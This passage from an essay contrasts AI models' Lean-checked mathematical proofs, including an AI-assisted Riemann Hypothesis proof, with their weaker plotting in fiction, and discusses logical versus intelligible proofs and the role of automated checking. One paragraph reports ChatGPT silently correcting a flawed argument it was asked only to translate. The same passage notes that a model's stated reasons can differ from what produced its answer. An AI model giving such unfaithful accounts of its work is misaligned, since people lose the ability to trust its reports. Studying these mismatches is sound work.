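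This is the strongest evidence against a general inability to grasp how things connect. A proof combines facts, and if a symbol changed its meaning between two files, the steps that rely on it would fail. Aaronson's (2026) ironic title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, borrows "stochastic parrots" from Bender and three co-authors, who used the phrase in 2021 for models that string words together without reference to meaning.

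Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, replies that the model did not do it alone, since an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. That is a fair point about who chose the direction, but it explains much less about the individual steps, because a person writing 1,000 lines a day would need more than 46 years to produce 17 million lines.

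A second reply is that the proof demonstrates the ability of a model working with a checker, while the LessWrong author's complaint was about models working without one. If a model wrote each file with 99.99 per cent reliability and nothing corrected it, the chance that all 175,187 files were free of errors would be about one in 40 million. So the proof almost certainly depended on finding and repairing mistakes along the way.

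Lean's check also doesn't show that every part of the proof has a purpose. Lean accepts a correct lemma even if it leads nowhere, much as a story can include a heron that serves no purpose. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the proof's real length at about 60,000 pages and suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

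### A valid proof and an explanation

Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people had digested them. The proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first because it had a version that people can read. The proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations came second because its general strategy was clear but it still needed a properly written paper. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. All three had formal versions, so they were equally trustworthy but differed in how much they explained.

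In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) call these two kinds of proof logical and intelligible. A logical proof establishes that a statement is true, while an intelligible one also lets mathematicians see why. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could write an enormous proof without first having ideas that other people could follow. Their distinction resembles Forster's between "and then" and "why?", except that each step of a logical proof does follow from the ones before.

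A readable account can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a flawed argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT instead corrected it, producing a valid proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

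Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In one estimate, the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version uses five. The theorem is proved either way, and they don't say that the written argument is wrong, but the Lean check doesn't show that it is correct. In mathematics too, a model's stated reason can differ from the steps that make its answer correct, just as it did when GPT-4o attributed its choice of recipe to the coating of a white pan.

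### Whether checking explains the contrast with fiction

Models may do better at proofs than at plots because a program can check a proof but not a character's motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

The best evidence that checking matters comes from within mathematics, where proofs can be compared with proofs. Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had. This shows that checking removes bad results, but it is weaker evidence on whether checking also teaches a model to reason better.

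The explanation is still an inference for fiction, because none of these studies varied the checking while keeping everything else the same. The proof took months of work with an internal model, while most of the story tests used older public models and a single request. Lean also requires a writer to state everything a step depends on. A story leaves most of that out, including the assumption that a key dropped in a lake stays there, so a model must supply more itself.

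The story-writing systems offer some support. A program can partly check a story for consistency, and checking each scene against a record roughly halved the detected contradictions in DeepSeek's longest stories. But reminding a model of the questions its story had left unanswered hardly changed how many it abandoned, perhaps because it had no way to check whether an answer was good.

The taxi models passed the test of making legal turns even though their maps were wrong, so a program that checked only for legal turns would have missed the problem. Rewarding a writing model for correct dates and eye colours might similarly fix those details without improving its characters' reasons for acting. Researchers could test this by having one model write detective stories with and without a program that checks the clues, then asking readers who don't know which is which whether the murderer had a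 convincing reason to kill.
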